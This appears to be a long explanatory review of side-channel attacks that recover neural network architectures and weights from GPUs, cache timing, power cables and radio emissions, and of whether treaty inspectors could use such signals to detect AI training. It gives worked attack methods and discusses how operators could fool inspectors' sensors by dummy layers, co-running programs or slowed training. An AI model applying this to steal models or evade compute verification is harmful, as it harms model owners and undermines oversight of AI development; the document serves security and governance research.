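# Side-channel inference of neural network workloads: what leaks, and whether inspectors could use it

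## What does a running neural network give away physically?

A side channel is information that a computation gives off unintentionally, through its power draw, electromagnetic emissions, timing or the memory it shares with other programs. Researchers have recovered secret cryptographic keys from how long a device took over a calculation, how much power it drew and even what noise it made. The chips that run neural networks leak information in the same way. Most large networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and the current a GPU draws rises and falls with its workload.

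Measurements at a GPU's power cable could help both thieves and inspectors. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, placed a $3 magnetic sensor beside the cable and reconstructed the design of the network the chip was running, which many companies treat as a trade secret. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the same kind of cable and determined whether the chip was training an AI model or using a finished one. They had inspectors in mind, because proposed agreements on AI development often limit large training runs, and someone would have to check those limits without relying on the chip owner's word.

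Side channels have also been used defensively. Gargiulo and Kulp point to a 2015 programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, on using analogue signals for security, and to later work that detected abnormal programs on small devices from their emissions. The new target is a data centre full of AI chips whose owner may not want others to know what the chips are running.

A trace is a recording of one side-channel signal over time. The sampling rate is the number of readings the sensor takes per second. A pattern that repeats faster than half that rate appears distorted in the trace or not at all. A probe taking 200,000 readings a second can follow patterns that repeat up to 100,000 times a second, while a meter taking ten readings a second can follow only those that repeat up to five times a second.

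### Why computation is visible

A chip computes by switching transistors, and each switch charges or discharges a tiny amount of circuitry, which costs energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the standard formula for a chip's power:

P = α C V² f + P_static

V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency, the number of cycles the chip runs per second. C is the capacitance of the chip's logic, a measure of how much charge it takes to switch all of it, and α is the fraction that actually switches in a given cycle. P_static is the power the chip draws whether or not anything switches.

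Both the operation and the data affect this formula's result. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers uses more circuitry than multiplying two 8-bit numbers, so it switches more capacitance per multiplication. The values being multiplied determine how many bits flip, and zeros flip hardly any.

To measure these effects, Kimpson and colleagues ran a matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU, in all 60 combinations of five number formats, six kinds of input values and two places in memory to fetch them from. Energy per operation ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The number format changed it by a factor of 13.5 and the input values by a factor of 1.88. The place in memory changed it by only 4%, though it would probably matter more for work that spends most of its time fetching data. The readings came from the GPU's own energy counter, on a single card,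 so the experiment measured the physical effect but did not test whether an outside sensor could detect it.

Maia and colleagues found that the signal beside their cable followed the kind of operation, not the particular numbers the chip was computing. This is compatible with the A100 result, where the extremes came from inputs of pure zeros and inputs built to flip as many bits as possible. A working network multiplies ordinary values on many parallel threads, and a sensor on the cable picks up only the threads' combined signal, so differences due to the data probably average out. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) still recovered these differences by holding a probe over the silicon and combining many thousands of traces.

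When a GPU's power draw changes, the current in its power cable changes too, and so does the magnetic field around the cable. That field weakens so quickly with distance that a sensor has to sit within millimetres of the cable. The GPU's memory clocks and voltage regulators also continuously emit radio waves, which travel much further. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) showed that a running network's memory traffic makes the strength of these signals rise and fall, just as an AM radio station transmits sound by varying the strength of a carrier wave. The radio signal is far noisier than the magnetic field next to the cable.

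### What the chip is computing

A neural network is made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using its own stored numbers, called weights, and usually applies a simple function, called an activation, before passing the result on. The network's architecture is the number, types and sizes of its layers and how they connect. Two companies can use the same architecture and have very different products because their weights differ.

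A network's architecture shows up in a trace because it determines how much work the chip does and in what order. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) gives the arithmetic for a fully connected layer, in which every input feeds every output. For a layer with N inputs and M outputs and a batch of B examples, the chip multiplies a B-by-N matrix by an N-by-M matrix of weights. This takes B × N × M multiplications, so doubling M doubles the work. GPUs also finish one step of a network before they start the next, and Maia and colleagues saw the signal drop sharply at each boundary, so a person could almost divide the trace into steps by eye.

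Weights leave no physical trace comparable to the architecture's, because they change the values being multiplied but not the number of multiplications. The largest models also have up to billions or trillions of weights, compared with perhaps a few hundred facts that describe an architecture.

Training sets a model's weights, and inference uses the finished model to produce outputs. Each training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the network turns a batch of examples into outputs. In the backward pass, the chip works backward through the layers to calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the error in those outputs. The optimizer update then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Inference needs only the forward pass because the weights don't change.

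The update is the most useful of these phases for an inspector. The chip reads and rewrites a very large number of weights but does little arithmetic on each, so Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit it, and their traces show a brief, deep dip in power. The dip is shorter when training updates fewer weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular and inexpensive way to customise an existing model, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added set, so its updates are easy to miss. On a large cluster, the GPUs also stop in every step to exchange results, which gives the whole run a visible rhythm of about one step a second.

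During language model inference, the chip reads the user's prompt in a short burst of heavy computation (prefill), then generates the answer one token, or word fragment, at a time (decode). Decoding is also a repeating cycle, which is one reason an inspector cannot assume that a periodic signal comes from training.

### Where an observer can stand

The closest observer is a program on the same processor. The attack by Yan and colleagues needs no instrument, only a way to run a program on the chip that serves the victim, which is plausible in a shared cloud. The program fills part of the shared cache (the chip's fast memory) with its own data, waits, and then times how long it takes to read that data back. A slow read means that the victim has used the same part of the cache in between. The sampling rate is how often the program can repeat this cycle. Yan and colleagues attacked ordinary processors,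 which in 2018 handled much of the world's inference, but *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), describes GPU versions that exploit the delays when a chip switches between customers.

A probe at the die, the chip's bare silicon, gives the finest detail but requires the closest physical access. Horvath and colleagues held a probe over an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU module whose die is exposed, and took 20 billion samples a second, or roughly 22 for each cycle of the chip's 920 MHz clock. At this resolution an attacker can recover weights by correlation power analysis, which tests guesses for each weight to find the one that best predicts the measured signal. On a bigger card the attacker would first have to remove the heatsink, which risks overheating the chip and shutting it down.

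The power cable is a more practical place to measure. An observer has to open the server but never touches the chip, and a wide range of sampling rates works. The $3 sensor took 47,000 readings a second, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used about 200,000, and Gargiulo and Kulp's probe took 10 million. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the signal of AI work lies mostly below 20,000 cycles per second, a range that even the cheap sensor just about covers.

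With an antenna, an observer doesn't need to enter the machine. Xiao and colleagues inferred network architectures from as far as 6 metres away, and through walls, at 8 million samples a second. That rate is enough because their receiver, tuned to around 5 billion cycles a second, removes the carrier wave and keeps only the slower variation in its strength. Horvath and colleagues tried something harder. They looked for traces of a language model's weights in the signal from an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, from 25 centimetres away and then from a metre away through glass. At 4 million samples a second, they found that the signal depended on the weights. They call this part of their work exploratory, and detecting that dependence falls far short of extracting the model.

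The most distant measurement point is a meter on the building's electricity supply. It needs no access to any server, and the verifier could fit one to an existing site and secure it against tampering. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) assume about ten readings a second, a million times slower than Gargiulo and Kulp's probe, and two a second were enough in their simulations. Each reading adds up the power drawn by every chip on the site, the cooling and everything else, after the power supplies have smoothed it. The meter therefore can't pick out individual operations, but it could detect the once-a-second cycle of a large training run.

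Power draw and radio emissions are the best-studied signals. Kimpson and colleagues also list microphones and thermal cameras beside the rack as sensors an inspector could own, but they took no measurements with either.

### The attacker and the verifier

Security researchers assume an attacker who wants exact secrets from one chip. Xiao and colleagues picture someone dressed as maintenance staff walking down the corridor outside an AI company with a receiver in a backpack. The victim does not know that anyone is listening, so it runs its network normally. The attacker can often buy the same model of GPU and practise on it, and some attacks also let the attacker choose the inputs and repeat the same computation as often as needed. An attacker who fails loses little and can try again.

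The verifier, an inspecting party that does not trust the operator of the chips, wants much less information than an attacker who is after the weights. It wants to know, for example, whether a cluster is training a model, or whether it is doing the work its operator declared. It can also negotiate for access that an attacker would have to gain covertly, such as permission to install a sensor and leave it there for months. But it has to cover thousands of chips, and it can't raise many false alarms, because each one means an investigation and perhaps an accusation between governments.

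The operator knows about the sensor. In Kimpson and colleagues' set-up, the operator cannot touch the probe but controls all the software on the GPU, and can choose the number formats, the input values, the clock speed and the chip's idle behaviour. These make up nearly everything on the right-hand side of the power formula. Unlike an ordinary victim, an operator with a training run to hide has good reason to adjust them. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warned that many ways of telling training from inference by chip activity look easy to fool, for instance by running the training 20% slower. Nobody had yet tested those methods against a determined operator, and the experiments of 2026 are largely an attempt to find out how far the warning holds.

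The traces an inspector keeps may well contain the information needed to steal a network's architecture. Kimpson's probe, meant for inspectors, takes readings about four times as often as the $3 sensor that Maia and colleagues used to recover whole architectures from the same kind of cable.

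## How can an outsider recover a network's architecture?

Because a GPU runs a network one step at a time, the trace of a full run is a chain of segments, one for each step. To recover the architecture, an attacker has to work out what kind of operation produced each segment and how large it was. There are too many possible architectures to guess blindly. Xiao and colleagues calculate that a 100-layer network with only five possible layer types could take about 10⁷⁰ forms, even ignoring layer sizes.

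Most published attacks target image classifiers, which consist mainly of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Its designer chooses settings called hyperparameters, including the number of filters, their size (3 by 3 pixels, for example) and the stride, which is how far a filter moves at each step. A pooling layer often shrinks the image between convolutions.

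Each kind of layer moves data in its own way, so it leaves a recognisable signature. Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *CLAIRVOYANCE*, recorded the radio signal from an NVIDIA RTX 2080, a gaming GPU. A convolution began with a burst of memory traffic, continued in an arc and ended with a gap, while a fully connected layer produced an even trace. Changing a convolution's settings made its trace longer or shorter but kept its general shape. The trace lasted about 14,200 samples with 32 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, about 27,500 with 64 and about 52,800 with 128. An outsider can therefore infer the type of layer from the shape of its trace and the amount of work from its length.

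A layer's running time alone doesn't identify it, because quite different layers can take the same time. In one set of measurements, a layer with 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels and a stride of 1 took about as long as one with 256 filters of 5 by 5 pixels and a stride of 4. Attackers narrow the possibilities by using the fact that a layer's output has to fit the next layer's input, and that designers tend to reuse a few familiar sizes. The attacks therefore work best on conventional designs.

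### A program on the same processor

Yan and colleagues' attack on ordinary processors required a program running on the victim's chip and knowledge of the victim's matrix multiplication library. Such libraries are usually easy to study. OpenBLAS is open source, and Yan and colleagues worked out the structure of Intel's closed library, MKL, by giving it larger and larger matrices and watching when its behaviour changed.

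Matrix multiplication leaks the sizes of large matrices because they don't fit in the cache. The library cuts them into blocks, copies each block into a buffer and works through them in nested loops. The block sizes are public constants, so an attacker who counts the copies can estimate how big the matrix is. To count them, the attacker monitors the parts of the cache that hold the code of the library's copying functions. Whenever the victim runs that code, the attacker's next timing measurement changes.

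Take an invented layer that applies 128 filters of 3 by 3 pixels to an input with 64 channels (a colour photograph has three) and produces an output image of 48 by 48 pixels. The library can compute it as a single matrix multiplication with three dimensions, all unknown to the attacker:

- m = 48 × 48 = 2,304, the number of positions in the output image
- k = 64 × 3 × 3 = 576, the number of weights in each filter
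- n = 128, the number of filters

On Yan and colleagues' test machine, OpenBLAS cut m into blocks of 512 and k into blocks of 256. It also shared any remainder equally between the last two blocks, so that neither was tiny. In the invented layer, m gives three full blocks and two smaller ones of 384. The attacker counts five blocks, sees that a small block takes 0.75 times as long as a full one, and calculates:

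m = (5 − 2) × 512 + 2 × 0.75 × 512 = 2,304

For k, the attacker counts three blocks and finds that a small one takes 0.625 times as long as a full one:

k = (3 − 2) × 256 + 2 × 0.625 × 256 = 576

The library copies the n dimension in strips of 24, so six strips mean between 121 and 144 filters. If designers choose multiples of 64, as Yan and colleagues assume, the number must be 128.

The attacker can now translate the matrix back into a layer. The previous layer had 64 filters, which gives this layer 64 input channels. Dividing 576 by 64 leaves 9, so each filter is 3 by 3. The 2,304 output positions make a 48-by-48 image.

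Real traces don't always allow such an exact calculation. When m or k is no more than twice the block size, the library never processes a full block, so the attacker has nothing to compare the smaller blocks with. For one layer of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the cache trace showed only that m was between 524 and 1,536. Yan and colleagues then found the correct value, 784, by using the rule that neighbouring layers must have compatible dimensions.

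ResNet-50 also has shortcuts, connections that carry data past several layers and merge it back in. The merge takes extra time, so an unusually long gap between two multiplications points to a shortcut. Looking for these gaps worked in the early parts of the network but failed in the later ones, where the matrices are small and the gaps are short.

Yan and colleagues measured the attack's success by comparing the number of possible architectures before and after it. They assumed that the attacker already knew the number and types of layers. Before the attack, each convolutional layer could have any of 32 filter counts and 11 filter sizes, or 352 combinations. They counted five distinct layers in VGG-16, another standard image classifier, which gives 352⁵, or about 5.4 trillion, possible architectures. They counted 16 distinct layers in ResNet-50, which gives 352¹⁶, or about 6 × 10⁴⁰, combinations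 of layer settings. The possible connections between layers multiply this by about a million.

| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.4 × 10¹² | 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| OpenBLAS, either timing method | 16 | 512 |
| MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe are two ways of timing the cache. Flush+Reload gives cleaner readings, but it requires the attacker and the victim to share one copy of the library in memory, which most cloud providers prevent for security reasons. Prime+Probe, the fill-and-time method described earlier, needs only a shared cache.

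The attack was weakest in the most realistic case. MKL handles small matrices with a simpler loop that Prime+Probe couldn't follow, which left far too many candidate architectures to try for ResNet-50. Leaving out one of the network's four modules would have cut the number to 41,472.

Searching a short list still costs money, because the attacker has to train each candidate to see how well it imitates the victim. At two days of GPU time per candidate and $3 an hour, Yan and colleagues put the cost at about $2,000 for VGG-16's 16 candidates and $74,000 for ResNet-50's 512. Later the same year, Liu and Srivastava (2020) reported in *GANRED* a cache attack that finds the exact architecture instead of a short list, and whose effort grows only in proportion to the number of layers.

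Yan and colleagues ran their test under conditions that favored the attacker. The victim ran on a single thread of a four-core workstation, and the attacker ran on another core under the same operating system. Readings from a cloud server with many customers would probably be noisier.

Other researchers carried the idea over to GPUs. According to Liang and colleagues, *Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2018) infers a model by monitoring the GPU's performance counters, which tally the chip's activity, from another program in the same cloud environment. *DeepSniffer* (Hu and colleagues, 2020) uses the volume of data that each step reads from and writes to memory, which an attacker can get through a side channel or by tapping the wires between the GPU and its memory. A trained model then combines these volumes with the usual order of layers in a network, since a pooling layer,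 for example, tends to follow a convolution. Maia and colleagues point out that this method picks layer sizes at random from preset lists instead of estimating them. An attacker may not need to share a GPU with the model. Mohammadi and colleagues describe *Spy in the GPU-box*, an attack that gets information about a model on one GPU from competition for cache space between GPUs.

Shared hardware would be of little use to an inspector. A thief can exploit it because cloud providers profit from putting many customers on one machine. In an inspection, the operator decides which programs share a chip. It could put the inspector's program on an idle processor, or reserve separate parts of the cache for separate programs. Some Intel processors support this partitioning, which Yan and colleagues list among the defences against their attack. The inspector could not independently confirm that the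 program was running next to the declared work. GPU counters have the same weakness, because the inspector reads them through software that the operator controls.

### A sensor on the power cable

Maia and colleagues needed no software on the victim's machine. With the $3 sensor beside the power cable, their attacker sends the network a single query. The attacker knows only the size of the input, not the input or output values. The query must contain enough images to keep the GPU busy, roughly 64 to 96 for networks that classify full-size photographs, because the signal from a smaller batch is too weak to read.

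Maia and colleagues say that sampling more slowly than the sensor's 47,000 readings a second would make it hard to detect the shortest operations, such as activation functions. Earlier attacks on small chips used probes that cost more than $1,500, and some required opening the chip's package.

Before the attack, the attacker runs known networks on a GPU of the same type and records the signal from each. Software logs when each step began and ended, which gives the correct label for every part of the recording. The log and the sensor run on different clocks, so Maia and colleagues started every recording with a short burst of heavy computation to line the two up. They recorded 500 networks this way, with about 71,000 steps in total.

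They then trained a classifier to label each reading with the kind of step that produced it. The classifier also uses the readings before and after each one, so it can learn which steps usually follow which. A clean-up stage merges neighbouring readings that have the same label and removes impossible sequences, such as a pooling step before the activation it should follow.

A second set of small neural networks estimates the hyperparameters, with one network for each hyperparameter of each layer type. Each takes as input a segment's average signal level and duration, along with the segment that follows. The next step, often an activation, processes the layer's whole output, so its duration helps show how large that output was.

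These estimates contain errors, and they usually contradict each other. Suppose that one layer appears to produce 130 values and the next appears to take in 126. The two numbers must be equal, and the whole number with the smallest total squared error is 128. Maia and colleagues do this for the entire network at once. They look for the whole numbers xᵢ that stay as close as possible to the first estimates xᵢ*:

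minimise Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

subject to the rules that any working network obeys. Adjacent layers must fit, the first layer must match the known input size, and each convolution must satisfy the formula that links its output width to its settings:

output = ⌊(input + 2 × padding − dilation × (filter size − 1) − 1) / stride + 1⌋

Padding is a border added around the image, dilation is the spacing between the pixels that a filter reads, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. An image 224 pixels wide, with filters of size 7, a stride of 2, padding of 3 and the usual dilation of 1, comes out 112 pixels wide. Maia and colleagues also require filter sizes to be odd, which is a design convention, not a mathematical necessity. This kind of problem, called integer programming, can be very slow to solve in general. But stride and dilation take so few values in practice that the attack can fix them first,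 and standard software then solves the rest easily, even with more than 1,000 unknowns.

On an NVIDIA Titan V, the classifier labelled 96.8% of readings correctly. This figure overstates how well the attack works, because three-quarters of the readings came from convolutions, which take the longest and are the easiest to recognise. The classifier was much worse at telling activation functions apart. The better measure is the number of steps someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the recovered sequence, divided by the number of steps in the true sequence. Of 64 test networks, 40 needed no corrections. The average over all 64 was 0.118, so the other 24 must have averaged about 0.31, or roughly one correction for every three steps.

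Maia and colleagues estimated the settings of convolutional layers with 96% to 97% accuracy. They also trained the recovered versions of seven well-known classifiers, which scored about as well as the originals on a standard image test. A good score doesn't prove that two designs match, however, since the recovered version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, scored about 85% where the original had scored 82%.

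The attack's accuracy depends heavily on training the classifier on a GPU similar to the target's. A classifier trained on one GTX 1080 worked nearly as well on a second card of the same model in a different computer. When Maia and colleagues trained on a mixture of GPU models and tested on one they had left out, accuracy ranged from 61% for the oldest card to about 94% for one whose close relatives were in the mixture. An inspector could learn which GPU a data centre uses by asking or by looking at the hardware.

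Maia and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by inserting extra steps whose results the network never used. The classifier still labelled these steps correctly but could not detect that their results were unused, so the recovered architecture was wrong. Running a second program on the same GPU also largely hid the network once that program was using 45% to 50% of the chip. Both defences slow the chip down or waste power. That might not be worthwhile for a company worried about thieves, but it might be for an operator with something to hide from an inspector.

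### An antenna across the room

The long-range attacks grew out of work on ordinary computer users. In 2022, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues recorded the radio signals from the memory clocks of AMD and NVIDIA graphics cards (*Graphics Peeping Unit*). A graphics card switches between a few memory speeds as its load changes, and each speed has its own radio frequency. The pattern of switching identified the website a person was visiting with up to 93.2% accuracy from 6 metres. They didn't try to recover neural networks, but they noticed that signal strength was linked to memory traffic on NVIDIA cards whose memory speed stays fixed.

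Liang and colleagues turned this into an attack that recovers a network's architecture. While a GPU runs a network, its memory clock settles at one speed, so the attacker can tune a receiver to a single band, around 1,700 MHz for the RTX 2080. Manufacturers vary the clock frequency slightly to meet limits on radio emissions, which spreads the signal across the band. Liang and colleagues had to learn the pattern of this variation from their own card and reverse it before they could filter out most of the noise.

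Liang and colleagues could pick out the layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 by eye from 2 metres away, both with and without a 16-centimetre drywall partition in between. The shortest layers were too brief to see, and with very small input images the layers could not be distinguished at all. They inferred pooling layers from the next convolution, which finishes sooner because it has a smaller image to process. They describe the results as preliminary and give no overall accuracy. Someone who already knows what VGG-16 looks like may also find its layers more easily than someone looking at an unknown network.

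Xiao and colleagues automated the process with a system called ModelSpy. Like the power-cable attack, it labels each moment of the trace, in this case a radio trace, with a type of layer and then estimates the layer's settings. Unlike that attack, it uses a transformer, a kind of neural network that can take the whole trace into account at once. Labelled radio recordings are slow to collect, so the team first trained ModelSpy on records of memory activity that a GPU can log about itself, using 2,300 architectures, and then adjusted it on radio recordings of 260. Skipping the first stage cut the share of correct labels from 97.6% to 92.5%.

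Researchers tested ModelSpy on 260 further architectures that were not in its training data. These included randomly generated networks and variants of four families (the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, and the language model BERT). The networks had between 2 and 152 layers and ran on five NVIDIA consumer graphics cards, the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti.

ModelSpy labelled 97.6% of moments correctly and got 94.0% of layer settings right. The antenna stood 1 metre from the computer by default, so these figures shouldn't be read as results for the 6-metre range also given in the paper's abstract. The 97.6% again mostly reflects long layers. On average, the recovered sequence needed 0.14 corrections per true layer, rising to 0.20 for the 101-layer version of ResNet. Xiao and colleagues also trained Maia and colleagues' power-cable method on the same radio signals, and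 its sequences needed 0.49. That method was not designed for a signal this noisy, so the comparison mostly shows how much harder it is to work at a distance.

Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of distance using 100 architectures on one card, the RTX 3060 Ti. At 5 metres, ModelSpy still labelled about 87% of moments correctly and got about 82% of the settings right. At 7 metres, the share of correct labels fell to 42%. Walls mattered less, and more than 90% of labels were correct behind wood, glass or concrete. Concrete reduced the accuracy of the settings only from 88.4% to 85.7%. A busy Wi-Fi router 1 metre from the computer reduced accuracy more than any of the walls, but its effect was small at 2 metres. In a preliminary trial, a dish antenna worked from more than 10 metres.

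Unfamiliar hardware and software were more of an obstacle. ModelSpy labelled only 70.5% of moments correctly on average when trained on one generation of cards and tested on another, compared with 85% to 92% within a generation. When Xiao and colleagues trained it on networks running in PyTorch and tested it on networks running in TensorFlow, its accuracy was 67%. Both are common tools for building networks, and they carry out the same layer in different ways. Training on both solved the problem, but an attacker can do this only with access to the victim's software. A large AI company may well write its own low-level GPU code. Maia and colleagues list such non-standard software as a defence, because the attacker would have no recordings to learn from.

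ModelSpy can't recognise a type of layer that was missing from its training data. This limits an attacker, since a secret architecture is most valuable when it contains something new. Most of the evidence concerns networks from public families or random combinations of standard parts.

The networks were also small enough to run on a single GPU. Operators split the largest language models across many GPUs, each handling part of the work. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the GPUs, but they left this for future work. Repeating blocks are visible in their traces from large language models, but they give no reconstruction accuracy for those models. BERT, the language model they did reconstruct, is from 2018 and tiny by current standards. The power-cable study recorded machines with several GPUs and found that the signals stayed separate as long as the cables were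 more than 7 millimetres apart, but it didn't try to reconstruct one network from several cables.

None of these studies attacked a data-centre GPU, and every target was running a network that had already been trained. Maia and colleagues think their method could extend to training if the attacker isolated the forward pass, and that the thousands of repeated steps might make it more accurate, but they didn't try it. An inspector looking for undeclared training therefore can't use the accuracy figures above to predict how well the same sensors would work.

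An attacker who recovers a network's architecture still lacks its weights. Xiao and colleagues show that the architecture is nevertheless useful for fooling the victim network. They trained their own copies of the recovered architectures and used them to craft images that the original networks would misclassify. Their success rate was within 4 percentage points of what they achieved with the exact architecture. To copy the model itself, the attacker would have to train the architecture from scratch or recover the weights, which none of the attacks in this section can do. Extracting weights from a GPU takes far more detailed measurements, such as those that Horvath and colleagues made with a probe over the silicon.

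## How can an outsider recover the weights?

An attacker who knows a network's architecture knows which multiplications the chip will perform and in what order, but not the weights it multiplies by. One power trace reveals little about the weights, because changing a weight alters the chip's power draw only slightly. Attackers therefore record the same computation many times with different inputs and look for a small but consistent relationship between inputs and measurements. The usual method, correlation power analysis, comes from attacks on the secret keys in smart cards.

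### Testing guesses against measurements

To use the method, the attacker needs to know the inputs and have a rule for predicting how much power the chip draws when it handles a given number. The simplest rule counts the 1-bits in the number's binary form, a count known as its Hamming weight. For example, 9 is 1001 in binary, so its Hamming weight is 2. The rule works on many simple processors because the wires that carry data reset to zero before each transfer, so each 1-bit adds a wire to charge.

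The attacker guesses a weight, multiplies it by each known input and counts the 1-bits in each product. These counts are the predicted power draw. The attacker then calculates how closely the predictions match the measurements, using the standard correlation coefficient:

r = Σ (pᵢ − p̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √( Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ (mᵢ − m̄)² )

Here pᵢ is the prediction for input i, mᵢ is the measurement for the same input, and p̄ and m̄ are the averages. If predictions and measurements rise and fall in exact proportion, r is 1, and if they are unrelated, r is close to 0. The attacker doesn't need to know how much power a 1-bit adds or how much the rest of the chip draws, because r doesn't change when every measurement is scaled up or shifted by the same amount.

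Suppose the secret weight is 3, the inputs are 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the power readings, in arbitrary units, are 2.1, 1.9, 4.0 and 3.1. Three of the possible guesses give these results:

| Guessed weight | Products | Predicted 1-bits | Correlation with readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 9, 15, 21 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 0.995 |
| 5 | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 2, 4, 3, 3 | −0.08 |
| 11 | 11, 33, 55, 77 | 3, 2, 5, 4 | 0.97 |

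The correct guess, 3, fits the readings best, and the attacker can rule out 5 immediately. But 11 fits almost as well, because its predictions happen to rise and fall in nearly the same pattern as those for 3. A little more noise in the readings could have put 11 first. With more inputs, the predictions for 3 and 11 would differ more often, and 11 would fit less well. Real measurements are much noisier than these, so attacks need hundreds to millions of traces.

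More traces would not help separate 3 from 6. Doubling a binary number moves every bit one place left and puts a 0 at the end, so the number of 1-bits stays the same. A guess of 6 therefore predicts 2, 2, 4 and 3, just as a guess of 3 does.

The attacker can often get around this by predicting the chip's running total instead of a single product. To compute one output of a layer, a chip multiplies each input by its weight and adds each product to a total, whose intermediate values are called partial sums. Suppose the total is 1 and the next input is also 1. A weight of 3 brings the total to 4, which has one 1-bit in binary (100), and a weight of 6 brings it to 7, which has three (111). An attacker who has already recovered the earlier weights can calculate the total before this step and so tell the two weights apart.

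Partial sums also allow a second prediction rule, the Hamming distance, which is the number of bits that flip when a new value overwrites an old one in the chip's storage. Replacing 5 (101) with 6 (110) flips two bits, although both numbers have the same Hamming weight.

The method is efficient because the chip handles only one or a few weights at a time, so the attacker can test them separately. A hundred 8-bit weights have 256¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, but testing each weight on its own takes only 25,600 guesses in total. The attacker can also use the same traces for every weight.

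### Microcontrollers

In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) used correlation power analysis on neural networks running on two microcontrollers, the small processors inside appliances and sensors. They held an electromagnetic probe close to each chip, an 8-bit Atmel and a more modern 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. The networks were tiny, with at most three hidden layers of 6, 5 and 5 neurons.

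Each weight was a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the power of two, and 23 for the fraction, which gives the digits. This format allows about 4 billion values. Batina and colleagues reduced the search by assuming that each weight lay between −5 and 5 and by accepting a precision of 0.01. They needed about 1,000 traces on the Atmel chip and about twice as many on the ARM chip.

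In one test, Batina and colleagues recovered 0.890625 where the true weight was 0.89. A thief can probably use such a weight, whereas a cryptographic key with one wrong digit is worthless. The researchers argue that weights can therefore be easier to attack than keys.

An attacker recovers a whole network layer by layer. Once they have the first layer's weights, they can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs to the second layer. Timing reveals the activation function. On the Atmel chip, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took about 6 microseconds, and softmax, which turns a layer's outputs into probabilities, took about 814. The effort grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

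This attack also required unusually little advance knowledge. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021), a survey, lists it as nearly black-box, while another weight-recovery attack in the same comparison required knowledge of the architecture and details of the hardware. Batina and colleagues also used the method with known weights to recover a secret input from a single trace, which was possible because the chip multiplies each input by many different weights.

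In *Guess My Weight* (October 2026), Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues recovered all 32 bits of a weight from a microcontroller. An exact value could matter in a layer-by-layer attack, where errors in one layer carry over into the attacker's calculations for the next. Their attacker first practises on a chip of the same type as the target, a Cortex-M4, using known weights. From 50,000 practice traces, covering 500 random networks, the attacker learns the typical power draw for each Hamming weight. The attacker then looks for the weight that makes the traces measured on the target chip most probable.

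The search starts with 40,001 evenly spaced candidates and then tests more closely spaced values around the best ones. As with 3 and 6, a weight and its half were hard to tell apart in the first round. Halving a floating-point number changes its exponent but not its fraction, so the products for the two weights have almost the same bits. The true weight was 1.43, and the six best candidates in that round were close to 1.43, its half, quarter, eighth and sixteenth, and −1.43.

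Fillo and colleagues separated these look-alikes by including all 32 bits in the final round, so that differences in the sign and exponent bits affect the result. In one run, the correct value ranked above its 1,024 nearest neighbours after seven traces, but the attack still chose 1.43/256 until it had 446 traces. Over 100 trials with randomly chosen traces, the attack succeeded 99% of the time with 171 traces and every time with 263 or more.

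Those figures are for one of the network's 67 weights, and it was the easiest to attack. It was used in the first multiplication of the run, and the attacker supplied its input directly. The practice chip and the target were the same physical board, so the result doesn't show that the attack would work on a different chip from the one used for practice. The chip ran at 7.37 MHz and did its floating-point arithmetic in software, which spreads each multiplication over many clock cycles and probably makes it easier to observe.

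### Small GPUs

A GPU is much harder to attack than a microcontroller because it runs hundreds of threads at once, its clock speed drifts, and its scheduler doesn't start each thread at exactly the same moment in every run. To their knowledge, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) were the first to recover a network's weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. In *BarraCUDA*, they attacked two NVIDIA modules made for devices such as cameras and robots, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano.

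Horvath and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture and owns an identical device to practise on. They studied NVIDIA's compiled code to learn the order in which the GPU adds its partial sums. On the practice device, they varied one weight and kept the others fixed to find the moment in the trace when that weight affected the signal. They then aligned the target's traces at that moment and tested their guesses.

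The researchers removed the heatsinks, cooled the modules with a fan and placed the probe beside capacitors in the power-supply circuit. They needed at least 5 billion samples a second to see any leakage, 25,000 times the rate of Kimpson's probe for inspectors.

The target was EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier with millions of weights:

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
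| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Layers attacked successfully | first two | first |
| Values recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect the traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to extract each weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

Aligning the Jetson Nano traces took another day or two. Recovering all 9,564 values at six minutes each would take about 40 days on one machine, although the work is easy to split among many. Horvath and colleagues say they lacked the computing resources to extract the full model, but that a well-funded company or state would have them.

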